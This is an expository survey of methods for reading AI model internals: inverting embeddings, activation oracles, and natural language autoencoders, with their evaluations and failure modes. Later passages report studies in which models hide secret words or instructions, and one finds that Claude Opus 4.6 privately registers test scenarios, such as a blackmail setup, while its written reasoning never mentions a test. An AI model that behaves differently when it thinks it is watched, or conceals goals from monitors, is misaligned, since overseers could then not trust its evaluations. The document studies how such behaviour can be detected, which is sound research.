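MiMiC and MiMiC+ usually changed the gender as intended. LEACE was supposed to remove it, but few of the resulting texts left the person's gender unclear. About two thirds read as male, whether the original described a man or a woman. One would expect this if the edit worked and the inverter then supplied its own gender, usually male, because a normal biography needs pronouns. A "he" in a LEACE text is therefore poor evidence that the embedding still encodes a man. In one LEACE text, the pronoun became "she" but the person was still "Mr. Robinson".

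The edits also seem to have lowered the text's quality somewhat. Avitan and colleagues conclude that annotators didn't significantly prefer the grammar of the originals, but their test counts every tie against the originals. Across the six conditions, annotators preferred the original's grammar 204 times and the edited text's 87 times, and rated 309 pairs equal. The edited texts were compared with the originals rather than the no-edit reconstructions, so inversion may have caused much of the difference.

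For vocabulary, the comparison does use the baseline. Avitan and colleagues calculated

log(frequency in edited texts / frequency in reconstructions without an edit)

for each word. If the inverter adds a word equally often with and without the edit, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. Changing men to women with MiMiC raised "ms" and "she's", as expected, but also "maternal" and "domestic", while "hardware" and "enterprise" became rarer. The opposite edit raised "developer" and "managers" and lowered "caring" and "classrooms". Doctors who became women often lost the title "Dr." and got "Ms" instead.

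The lists of most-changed words also include "wallpapers", "murya" and long strings of digits, which have no obvious connection with gender. Inversion probably produced some of the changes by accident, and it's easy to find themes in such lists after seeing them. For example, Avitan and colleagues interpret an increase in "leaders" as a shift towards femininity and an increase in "authority" as a shift towards masculinity.

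They also used the texts to train classifiers that predict a person's profession. Accuracy was 86.4% after training on the original biographies and 81.5% after training on the no-edit reconstructions, so inversion damages information about professions even before any edit. The classifier trained on the originals recognised professions at different rates for men and women, with an average gap of 14.3 percentage points. Adding MiMiC+ texts to the originals reduced the gap to 10.6 points, with an accuracy of 85.8%. Simply deleting pronouns and other signs of gender reduced it to 11.2 points. Extra paraphrases might help even without the edit, so adding the no-edit reconstructions to the originals would have been a better control.

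### Barry Wax and family law

One of the original texts describes Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer who handles "a variety of different issues" and was selected for the 2017–2018 Super Lawyers list. After MiMiC, the text describes a "Ms. Wax" who works in labor and employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law. After MiMiC+, she practises "all areas of family law", including child custody. The original mentions none of these specialities.

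The edit could have added family law directly. Suppose an embedding has one number for gender and one for family law, and the averages are (−1, 0.2) for men and (1, 0.6) for women. Moving from the men's average to the women's adds (2, 0.4), so a man at (−1, 0) becomes a woman at (1, 0.4). The edit adds some family law because the women in the examples practised it more often than the men. Calculating the edit from men and women with the same specialities would remove this effect. If family law still appeared, the cause could be the inverter, or the encoder, which might use similar features for women and family law regardless of the examples.

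The inverter was trained on biographies, and lawyers' biographies often list practice areas. After writing "Ms.", it might add "family law" because the two often appeared together in its training texts, even if the edited vector contained nothing about family law.

If a reconstruction from the unedited embedding also lists family law, the edit isn't needed to explain it, but if family law is missing, that alone doesn't show that the edit caused it. The published example compares the edited versions only with the original, not with a no-edit reconstruction. However, the LEACE version keeps Wax male and breaks off after "a variety of practice areas including:", so the inverter was about to produce a list even without changing Wax to a woman. The list therefore probably comes from the inverter, but the choice of family law might not.

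If the reconstruction without an edit doesn't list family law, the cause is still uncertain. In one pair of texts, the reconstruction without an edit says the American Board of Pediatrics certified a paediatrician, while the MiMiC version says an academy of nurse practitioners did. This looks like a gender association. In another pair, "Smeath School of Business" became "Smeal School of Business", which has nothing to do with gender. Any change to the vector can make the inverter choose different details, so a detail that differs between the two texts wasn't necessarily part of the edit. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely separate the effects of the edit from those of the inverter, which often changes numbers and places.

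A round-trip check can help test whether the edited vector supports the detail "family law". A researcher could encode the text about Ms. Wax, replace "family law" with "tax law", encode it again and compare both embeddings with the edited vector. If the family-law version is clearly closer, and remains so with other wordings, the vector supports that detail. If the two are equally close, "family law" is a confabulation. The texts compared have to be similar because a text with several wrong details can still reach a similarity of 0.99, as with Nabo Gass. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the association came from the examples used to calculate the edit or from the encoder.

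If even the closest candidate text is far from the edited vector, the inverter may be working outside the conditions it was trained for. Morris and colleagues found that adding a small amount of random noise to GTR-base's embeddings reduced search quality by only 2%, but cut the overlap between reconstructions and originals to 13% of its previous value. A vector can therefore still be good enough for search when the inverter can no longer recover the wording. However, an edit like MiMiC isn't random noise, and an inverter trained on noisy vectors might cope better.

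### Testing the edited vector without turning it into text

Another option is to pass the edited representation through the rest of the network and measure the output. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, did this with grammar in BERT. One of their sentences was "The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling". The missing word could be "was", if only the dog fell, or "were", if the woman saw both of them falling.

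Probes were trained to predict how far apart two words are in a sentence's grammatical tree. Backpropagation then changed one layer's activations step by step until the probe's prediction matched one of the sentence's two possible readings. BERT's remaining layers used the changed activations to predict a missing word.

Editing the middle-layer activations with a three-layer probe made plural verbs more likely when the edit favoured the plural reading, and singular verbs more likely when it favoured the singular reading. General damage to the activations would not shift the verbs in opposite directions to match the reading. Edits made with probes that predict a word's depth in the syntax tree had no consistent effect.

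Tucker and colleagues repeated the test on a BERT model trained to answer questions. The probes accurately read grammatical information from its activations, but changing that information had small and inconsistent effects on its answers. This suggests that the model doesn't use it, though Tucker and colleagues say they can't prove this. Turning the activations into text couldn't have shown this, because an inverter can recover information that the network ignores.

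The disadvantage is that someone has to decide in advance which outputs to watch. For the sentence about the dog, Tucker and colleagues compared only five words, so they would have missed an unexpected effect on any other word. An inverter's output can suggest possibilities to test directly, such as family law. Because GTR-base is a search model, a researcher could compare Barry Wax's vector, before and after the edit, with the embeddings of texts about family law and tax law. If only the similarity to family law rose, that would show, without relying on an inverter, that the edit moved the vector in that direction.

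### Keeping the random choices fixed

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, ask what a model would have written if someone had edited it beforehand. A language model usually chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities, so running an edited model again gives a different sentence partly by chance. Their method keeps the random part fixed. At each position, it describes the choice of token as

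token = the w with the highest score(w) + noise(w)

If the noise comes from a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, this gives every token the same probability as the softmax.

Suppose "Paris" has a score of 2 and "Rome" a score of 1, and their noise values are 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the model writes "Paris". If an edit raises the score of "Rome" to 1.2, its total is 2.1 and the model still writes "Paris". If the edit raises it to 2, its total is 2.9 and the model writes "Rome". For an existing sentence, the noise is unknown, but it must have given the observed tokens the highest totals. Ravfogel and colleagues randomly sample noise values that meet this condition, then run the edited model with them. Without an edit, the method returns the original sentence exactly, so reconstruction errors can't be mistaken for effects of an edit.

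Turning edited embeddings back into text can reveal an edit's side effects. One edit changed GPT-2 XL so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When this edit was applied to 500 continuations of Wikipedia sentences with no particular connection to the museum, about 10 to 15% of the text changed, less than with the other kinds of edit tested. In sentences about the Louvre, the new version gave the location as Rome 55% of the time and Paris the rest of the time. Other details also changed. One sentence had credited the museum to Bernard le Gendre in 1308, but the new version credited it to a Pope Hadrian in 1108.

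These invented details come from the edited model itself, so they are better evidence about its behaviour than the details in an inverted biography. They still don't show that the edit contained information about a pope, because once the model has written "Rome", it continues from text that includes that word, and each new difference can lead to more. The method also can't replace inversion for GTR-base, because it needs a model that writes text, and GTR-base only turns text into vectors.

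Which token the model would have chosen after an edit depends on how one assumes it makes its random choices. One way is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into sections as long as the tokens' probabilities and pick a random point. Suppose the order is Paris (0.5), Rome (0.3), London (0.2) and the point is 0.75, which falls in Rome's section. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the same point falls in London's section. But if London comes first in the order, the point falls in Rome's section both before and after the edit. Both orders give the same probabilities, so one can't tell which counterfactual is right by sampling from the model.

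The Gumbel method avoids this dependence on order and changes a token only if the edit raised the new token's probability relative to the old one's. Other methods also have this property. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the Gumbel distribution is the only one that works if each token's total is its score plus independent noise of the same kind. They justify that assumption by its simplicity and long use in research on how people make choices.

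## Asking a language model what an activation contains

A verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activation in words or answers a question about it, such as "Is the model uncertain about something?" Its answer could include something the other model has worked out but not written down, or it could come only from the prompt and the verbalizer's own knowledge.

### Inserting an activation into a prompt

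Suppose a language model, the target, reads "the city with the Eiffel Tower", and a researcher records its activation at the last token. The researcher then gives the verbalizer the prompt "x is the capital of" and replaces the embedding of "x" with the activation. If the activation contains something like "Paris", and the verbalizer's layers can use it there, the verbalizer will probably continue with "France".

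The verbalizer is usually a copy of the target, so its layers already work with vectors similar to the target's activations. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) and SelfIE (Chen and colleagues, 2024) rely on this similarity and need no training. However, the verbalizer's first layer normally receives embeddings, which may be quite different from an activation taken from a middle layer. Researchers can insert the activation at a later layer instead, but they don't know in advance which layer will work.

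Evaluations of Patchscopes usually try every layer. For a model with 32 layers, this gives 32 outputs, and the answer counts as correct if any of them contains the right word. If each output had an independent 5% chance of containing the word by luck, at least one would contain it 81% of the time.

### Training a verbalizer to answer questions

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced LatentQA, which trains the verbalizer on questions about activations. The training data are artificial conversations in which the assistant follows an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The verbalizer receives activations from part of the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The correct answer follows from the instruction, so the verbalizer can be trained to give it.

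Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added two kinds of training data. The first consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, adapted from seven existing classification datasets. In the second, the verbalizer receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and must predict the tokens just before or after them. The second kind needs no labels, so it can be made from any text, and it makes up about 60% of the roughly one million examples. They call the trained verbalizer an activation oracle.

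The oracle's prompt contains a question mark as a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that position:

h′ = h + ‖h‖·v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and v is (0, 20), the formula adds (0, 5) to h and gives (3, 9). The oracle receives the direction of v but not its length. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector to h rather than replace h, because replacement made the activations grow too large during training.

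Asking for nearby tokens is a form of inversion, so this training teaches an oracle to recover text. The LatentQA questions may also teach it to guess. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) points out that an activation often doesn't contain the prompt details these questions ask about. When the answer is missing, the oracle can still lower its training error by giving common answers.

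### Three tests for information beyond the prompt

Li and colleagues asked whether verbalizers provide privileged information, meaning information available from the target's activations but not from its prompt or from questioning it. They compared Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA with a model that received only the original text and the question. All three used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was also the target. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

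| Task | Patchscopes | LatentQA | Text only | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Foods and countries | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Maker of a product | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
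| Average | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The model with only the text did as well on average as LatentQA, the trained verbalizer, and much better than Patchscopes. With Ministral, another model of about the same size, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.61 for LatentQA and 0.27 for Patchscopes. A high score on these tasks is therefore not evidence of privileged information.

The tie doesn't show how the trained verbalizer got its answers. The text-only model had the same weights as the target, so it stored the same facts. If the target could name 82 of 100 currencies and its activations already encoded those names by the middle layers, a verbalizer that decoded them perfectly would also score 0.82.

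The Patchscopes figures are also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same experiment one layer after another, instead of in parallel on separate GPUs, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

Their second test, shown in the last column of the table, checked whether a verbalizer could answer by recovering the text. They trained an inverter on 8.8 million web passages, used it to reconstruct each prompt from its layer-15 activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model along with the question. With activations from every token, the reconstructions were nearly perfect, and the answers again averaged 0.64.

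Patchscopes uses a single activation, and the inverter recovered the text much less accurately when it was given only one. Answers based on these poor reconstructions scored higher than Patchscopes on some tasks and lower on others, but Patchscopes had 32 attempts at each question. With one attempt, Patchscopes scored between 0.06 and 0.16, and answers based on reconstructions from the better of two inverters scored higher on five of the six tasks.

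The second test shows that the activations contain enough of the prompt to explain the trained verbalizer's scores. The verbalizer may still not be recovering the prompt, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

For the third test, Li and colleagues trained the target model, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. In the first version of the test, these facts fitted stereotypes about the people's names. The LatentQA verbalizer got the country right 72% of the time, but the text-only model, which had not been trained on the biographies either, was also right 36% of the time.

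When the researchers shuffled the facts among the names, the LatentQA verbalizer scored between 0 and 8%. Its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned. When they also invented the facts, both verbalizers scored zero on every question, even though the target had learned the answers.

The researchers then did the reverse, training the verbalizer on invented biographies that the target had not been trained on. A verbalizer that reported only information in the target should have scored no better than chance, but the LatentQA verbalizer averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. The averages were no higher, at 24% and 35%, when the target had also been trained on such biographies. Each question in these last two experiments had at most ten possible answers, so some correct guesses are likely.

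This is the strongest of the three tests, because it shows that verbalizers can report information that the target doesn't contain. The scores of zero are harder to interpret. A target given only a person's name may not retrieve that person's favourite food until someone asks about it, in which case the activation wouldn't contain it. A simple probe trained on the activations averaged only 25%, so the facts may have been hard for any method to read. Li and colleagues also note that they used fairly small models and mostly tested question answering.

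### Facts and secrets that aren't in the text

Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own version of the shuffled test. They trained models on 500 biographies and interviews for each of 100 invented people, then prompted the models with "My name is" followed by one of the names. The oracle received the resulting activations and had to give details such as the person's favourite food.

For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained verbalizer to 14% with the fully trained oracle. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles were trained on the original models' activations and never saw the biographies. Recovering the input text would have given them only a name, so some of the correct answers probably came from what the target had learned. The untrained verbalizer is an imperfect control, though, because training could also have improved the oracle's guesses.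 Running the same oracle on a target that hadn't learned the biographies would show how often it guesses correctly.

Another test used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In a separate test, models followed instructions that they wouldn't reveal, and the oracle identified the instructions in 59% of cases, compared with 52%.

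*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a cleaner version of the secret-word test, using verbalizers trained by reconstruction. Three models with different secret words processed the same text, and the verbalizers' answers differed for all three. Recovering the text can't explain these differences, because it was the same each time.

A description can include the correct word by chance. In a similar experiment, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counted how often each secret word appeared in descriptions of models with other secrets. Most words rarely did, but for one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of these descriptions, so finding it in a description is weak evidence that it is the secret word.

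These models are also unusual because they were trained towards a single behaviour, which may push all of their activations in one direction, much as a steering vector does. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) that oracles detect steering vectors well. When they steered a model very weakly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected this before the model's text showed any change. Ordinary conversation made up 90% of the secret-word models' training data to reduce this problem, but Karvonen and colleagues agree that more realistic tests are necessary.

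### The same words in a different context

Jakkli and colleagues therefore tested an oracle on an ordinary model, Qwen3-32B. In one experiment, they gave the model problems, some of which lacked necessary information. For example, one prompt gave the length and width of a swimming pool, while another gave only its floor area. In both cases, they inserted the same neutral phrase, such as "That means we only need to", into the model's reasoning and gave the oracle only the activations at those words.

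The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing for both members of 53 of the 54 pairs, and it never identified what was missing. It also reported missing information in 59% of the cases where the prompt was complete. This suggests that it relied mostly on the words themselves. But if the activations at those words contained nothing about the missing dimensions, even a perfect oracle would have given the same answer twice. A probe trained on the same activations could have tested whether they contained that information.

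Another experiment tested whether the oracle could predict the answer to an arithmetic problem just before the model wrote it. The oracle repeatedly gave 10 and 12, even when the right answer was 138 or −8369. In a set of the oracle's answers about reasoning problems, about half were judged vague, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any problem. More specific answers were sometimes badly wrong. During a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

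Other results were more favourable. The researchers collected 2,300 points where the model was about to reconsider its reasoning and asked the oracle why. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. About half of these remained after the researchers removed cases that another model could answer from the preceding text, so the oracle sometimes found something that the nearby text didn't make obvious.

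Bauer and colleagues, who include researchers from both earlier teams, argue that some of the poor results come from how researchers score yes-or-no questions. Suppose an oracle gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when the right answer is yes and 0.2 when it is no. It will always answer "no" and be right half the time, even though its probabilities separate the two cases perfectly. AUC measures this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher probability of "yes" than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 means guessing.

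One experiment tested whether an oracle could detect that a model was adjusting its answer to please the user. The oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but its AUC was 0.83. The difference between the two scores doesn't fully explain the earlier results, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUC on a similar task and found values between 0.55 and 0.60.

Bauer and colleagues also built a benchmark, AObench, with several tests that are meant to be hard to pass by recovering the text. One checks whether the oracle's answers differ when it is given activations from identical tokens in different contexts. They then made new training questions meant to require more than the text. Another language model split the target's written reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from that part's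 activations.

The average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, with these questions, activations from five layers instead of one, more of the target's own writing, and a stronger injection. The new questions made the answers more specific, but at first they also made invented details more common. After the other changes, the score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

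In an early experiment, the researchers trained a similar model on the preceding text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this result reliable enough to be strong evidence. If further experiments confirmed it, an oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains certain information, but it would be no better for monitoring a model than a reader of the text.

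### Leading questions and confident mistakes

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained their own oracles for Claude Opus 4.6. They took verbalizers already trained by reconstruction and trained them further on the LatentQA questions. These oracles did better than one trained on the questions alone. Training first on predicting the preceding tokens, instead of on reconstruction, often worked about as well and took less compute. But after two or three million such examples, the oracles in one test gave attempted reconstructions of the preceding text instead of answers to the question.

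Simple changes to a question's wording moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. One test looked for cases where a model deliberately gave a poor answer for safety reasons. The researchers could ask the oracle why the assistant had answered as it did, or whether it had done so out of ethical concern. The second question contains a possible explanation, so the oracle can answer yes without finding any sign of ethical concern in the activation.

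The oracles' false answers also sounded confident. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about users choosing memorable brand names. They found such answers harder to recognise as false than mistakes in descriptions written without a question, because the oracle can build its answer around the question. They think their simple training, which used a single narrow set of questions, probably made both problems worse.

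Asking the same question several times can help catch guesses. In a secret-word test, the oracle that Bauer and colleagues used was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. Agreement doesn't help when an oracle repeats the same mistake, as when it kept answering 10 and 12 to different arithmetic problems.

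### Writing out the text before answering

When an oracle gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether it misread the activation or made a mistake in answering. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, separate the two steps. Their method, AVPO, first reconstructs a whole text from the activation of its last token, without seeing any question. Another model then answers the question using only this reconstruction, which anyone can read to check whether it contains the answer.

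The inverter first learns to reproduce the original texts. It then writes eight reconstructions of each training text, and each one gets a score:

R = 0.35·G + 0.35·D + 0.3·A

G measures how well another model can use the reconstruction to answer a question about the text's main point, and D does the same for a question about a detail. A compares the names and numbers in the reconstruction with those in the original. If the original contains four names and the reconstruction contains only one of them, A is 0.40, because the reconstruction has no wrong names but is missing three of the original's. Adding an invented name lowers A to 0.33, so the score penalizes made-up details.

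Training then uses pairs of reconstructions, a better one z⁺ and a worse one z⁻, to reduce

−log σ(β·[log(π(z⁺)/π₀(z⁺)) − log(π(z⁻)/π₀(z⁻))])

Here π is the probability that the current inverter gives a reconstruction, and π₀ is the probability before this stage of training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start of this stage, π equals π₀ and the loss is 0.693. Doubling the probability of the better reconstruction and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss to 0.626.

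Zhao and colleagues tested the method on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using texts of up to 64 tokens. The average score for main points and details rose from 0.458 before this second stage to 0.608 after four rounds of it. An activation oracle scored 0.423, a LatentQA verbalizer 0.475 and the best earlier method 0.492. A smaller inverter based on Qwen3-4B reached 0.624. In a separate one-round experiment, training on only the better reconstructions barely improved the scores, so the comparison with worse ones is important. The training also made the reconstructions repetitive. In more than a quarter of those written by the Llama inverter, at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats.

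To test for invented details, they used 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, a kind of text that wasn't in the training data:

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% |
| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
| AVPO after four rounds | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
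| No information about the patient | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

AVPO invented far fewer names, mainly because it usually gave no name. The share of invented names was already 6% before the second stage of training and rose slightly afterward, so that stage didn't cause the reduction. The second stage also lowered the accuracy for sex to what a model could achieve without any information about the patient, but it raised the score for recovering the patient's main complaint from 0.38 to 0.51, about the same as the oracle's.

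The scores measure how well AVPO recovers the original text, so they don't show whether it finds privileged information. By design, the method reconstructs the prompt and answers from it, which is what Li and colleagues suspected other verbalizers of doing. Given a perfect reconstruction of the question about the animal that spins webs, the second model could answer "spider" from its own training, whether or not the target had computed that answer.

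## Natural language autoencoders

Zhao and colleagues trained an inverter to recover the text that produced an activation. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that trains a verbalizer to describe an activation so that a second model can rebuild it from the description. They call the two models together a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. An autoencoder turns its input into a compact code and restores the input from that code, and here the code is a few short paragraphs of English. Training needs no questions or correct answers, so a description can mention something no researcher thought to ask about, but training also does not include a check on whether the description is true.

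### Two models trained on one error

Both models start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives one activation h, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the target, in place of a token's embedding in a fixed prompt. It then writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor has only the target's layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z, and a learned matrix and offset turn its last activation into a vector ĥ. The researchers scale every activation to a length of 1 and train both models to make the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

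FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and h̄, and 0.15 between the activations and their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

If the verbalizer starts as a plain copy of the target model, it writes nonsense at first, because its early layers normally receive embeddings, not activations. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the features of the text that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They then train the verbalizer to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation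 from the summary. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Because Opus 4.5 sees only the text, the verbalizer at this stage learns to imitate Opus 4.5's guesses about what the target model is doing.

After the warm start, the two models train together, and each step updates both. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with backpropagation adjusting its weights to move ĥ closer to h. Backpropagation can't pass through the description to the verbalizer, because the description consists of discrete, sampled tokens, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the update makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely. If three descriptions give errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, descriptions like the first become more likely and those like the third less likely. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer's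 word choices close to those it would have made just after the warm start.

The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. It ends between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### Why a good score doesn't require true or readable text

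The error depends only on the difference between the two vectors, not on whether the text between them is accurate. If the verbalizer writes "cat" for activations from texts about dogs and "dog" for those from texts about cats, a reconstructor that has learned the same swap rebuilds both vectors as well as it would from correct descriptions. Meaningless strings of letters would work too. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text while the FVE went up. Only the warm start and the penalty tie the words to their usual meanings, and neither compares a particular claim with the activation.

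Copying out the prompt is another way to get a good score, since the reconstructor contains the layers that computed the activation. Descriptions sometimes quote the text, but they are too short to hold all of it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured how well partial copying can score. They gave a verbalizer for the open model Qwen3-8B the activations of 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64, while the 12-activation NLA reached about 0.8. An FVE of 0.64 would be within the usual range for an NLA, although the 12 copied tokens explain nothing.

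Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the descriptions by rewriting them without changing their meaning. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. The FVE would have fallen more if the descriptions had contained a code that depended on exact wording or order. Shortening them to two or three sentences lowered the FVE a lot, but that also removes information.

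These tests are good evidence that the reconstructor uses the meaning of the words, but they can't show that the words are true. In the example with the swapped animals, a French translation would turn "cat" into "chat", and the reconstructor could still produce the activation for a dog.

### Replacing a rabbit with a mouse

Avitan and colleagues edited an embedding and read the result as text. With an NLA, a researcher can instead edit the text and use the edited text to change the activation.

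Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The autoencoder's description of its internal representation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit several times. Earlier work using other methods had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 also considers its rhyme at this point.

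The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They ran the original and the edited description through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two vectors, and added it to the real activation:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

h′ = h + α·‖h‖·Δ/‖Δ‖

AR is the reconstructor, and α sets the strength of the change. Using the difference between two reconstructions avoids some of the reconstruction error. Suppose the real activation is (4, 0, 3), where the numbers stand for "rabbit", "mouse" and everything else. The reconstructor turns the original description into (3, 0, 1) and the edited one into (0, 3, 1), losing most of the third number both times. Replacing the activation with (0, 3, 1) would keep that loss, but it cancels out in the difference, (−3, 3, 0). With α = 0.8,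 the new activation is about (1.2, 2.8, 3), which makes "mouse" stronger than "rabbit" and leaves the third number unchanged.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", about equally often. The researchers put the overall success rate at roughly 50%, and some lines were incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA came from the layer where earlier work had located the planning, so the choice of layer may partly explain the failure on Opus 4.6.

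A push towards "mouse" could make the model more likely to write that word, whether or not it had planned a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the resulting difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than after a random push of the same kind, and all its answers were still numbers. The edit didn't name any odd number, so it must have acted on something that influences the choice. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and it didn't appear in the public version of the model.

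### Which claims to trust

Descriptions contain many confabulations. To measure them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims about each text and check them. Claims about a theme, such as "historical records of the Joseon dynasty", were true more often than claims that named a person or gave a quotation. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, one text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a particular Korean chronicle that the text didn't mention.

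Recurring claims are also more reliable. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim in the final description had already appeared in earlier descriptions. True claims recurred more often than false ones. But a verbalizer may also repeat a claim regardless of the input. For example, descriptions of secret-word models often mentioned "book", whatever the secret word was. Recurrence is therefore stronger evidence when the claim rarely appears in descriptions of unrelated texts.

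The reconstructor offers a third check. If a claim corresponds to something in the activation, deleting it should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated false ones. But the results varied so much across individual texts that the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

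The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the FVE rose. All of these results concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody knows whether claims about the model's processing are wrong as often, or whether the same signs of reliability apply to them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for themes and test the resulting ideas with other methods. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, in one case before the user had mentioned vodka, the first plausible cue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Those examples are the evidence for the explanation, but the researchers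 might not have looked for them without the descriptions.

### Measuring whether a model registers a test

Developers test models in staged situations, and a model that recognises the staging may behave better than it would in real use. In one test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but didn't. It never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

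To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and had a language model grade them. They counted a response as evaluation-aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. Since nobody can observe what a model takes its situation to be, they changed the situation in three ways and checked whether the measure moved as expected:

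| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests compared with real use | The measure was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test |
| Steering towards or away from evaluation awareness | The measure rose or fell as expected on all six tests |
| Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic | The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, though several differences were within the noise |

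Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method to the public, reports rates of 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding. The rate for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai was less than 1%.

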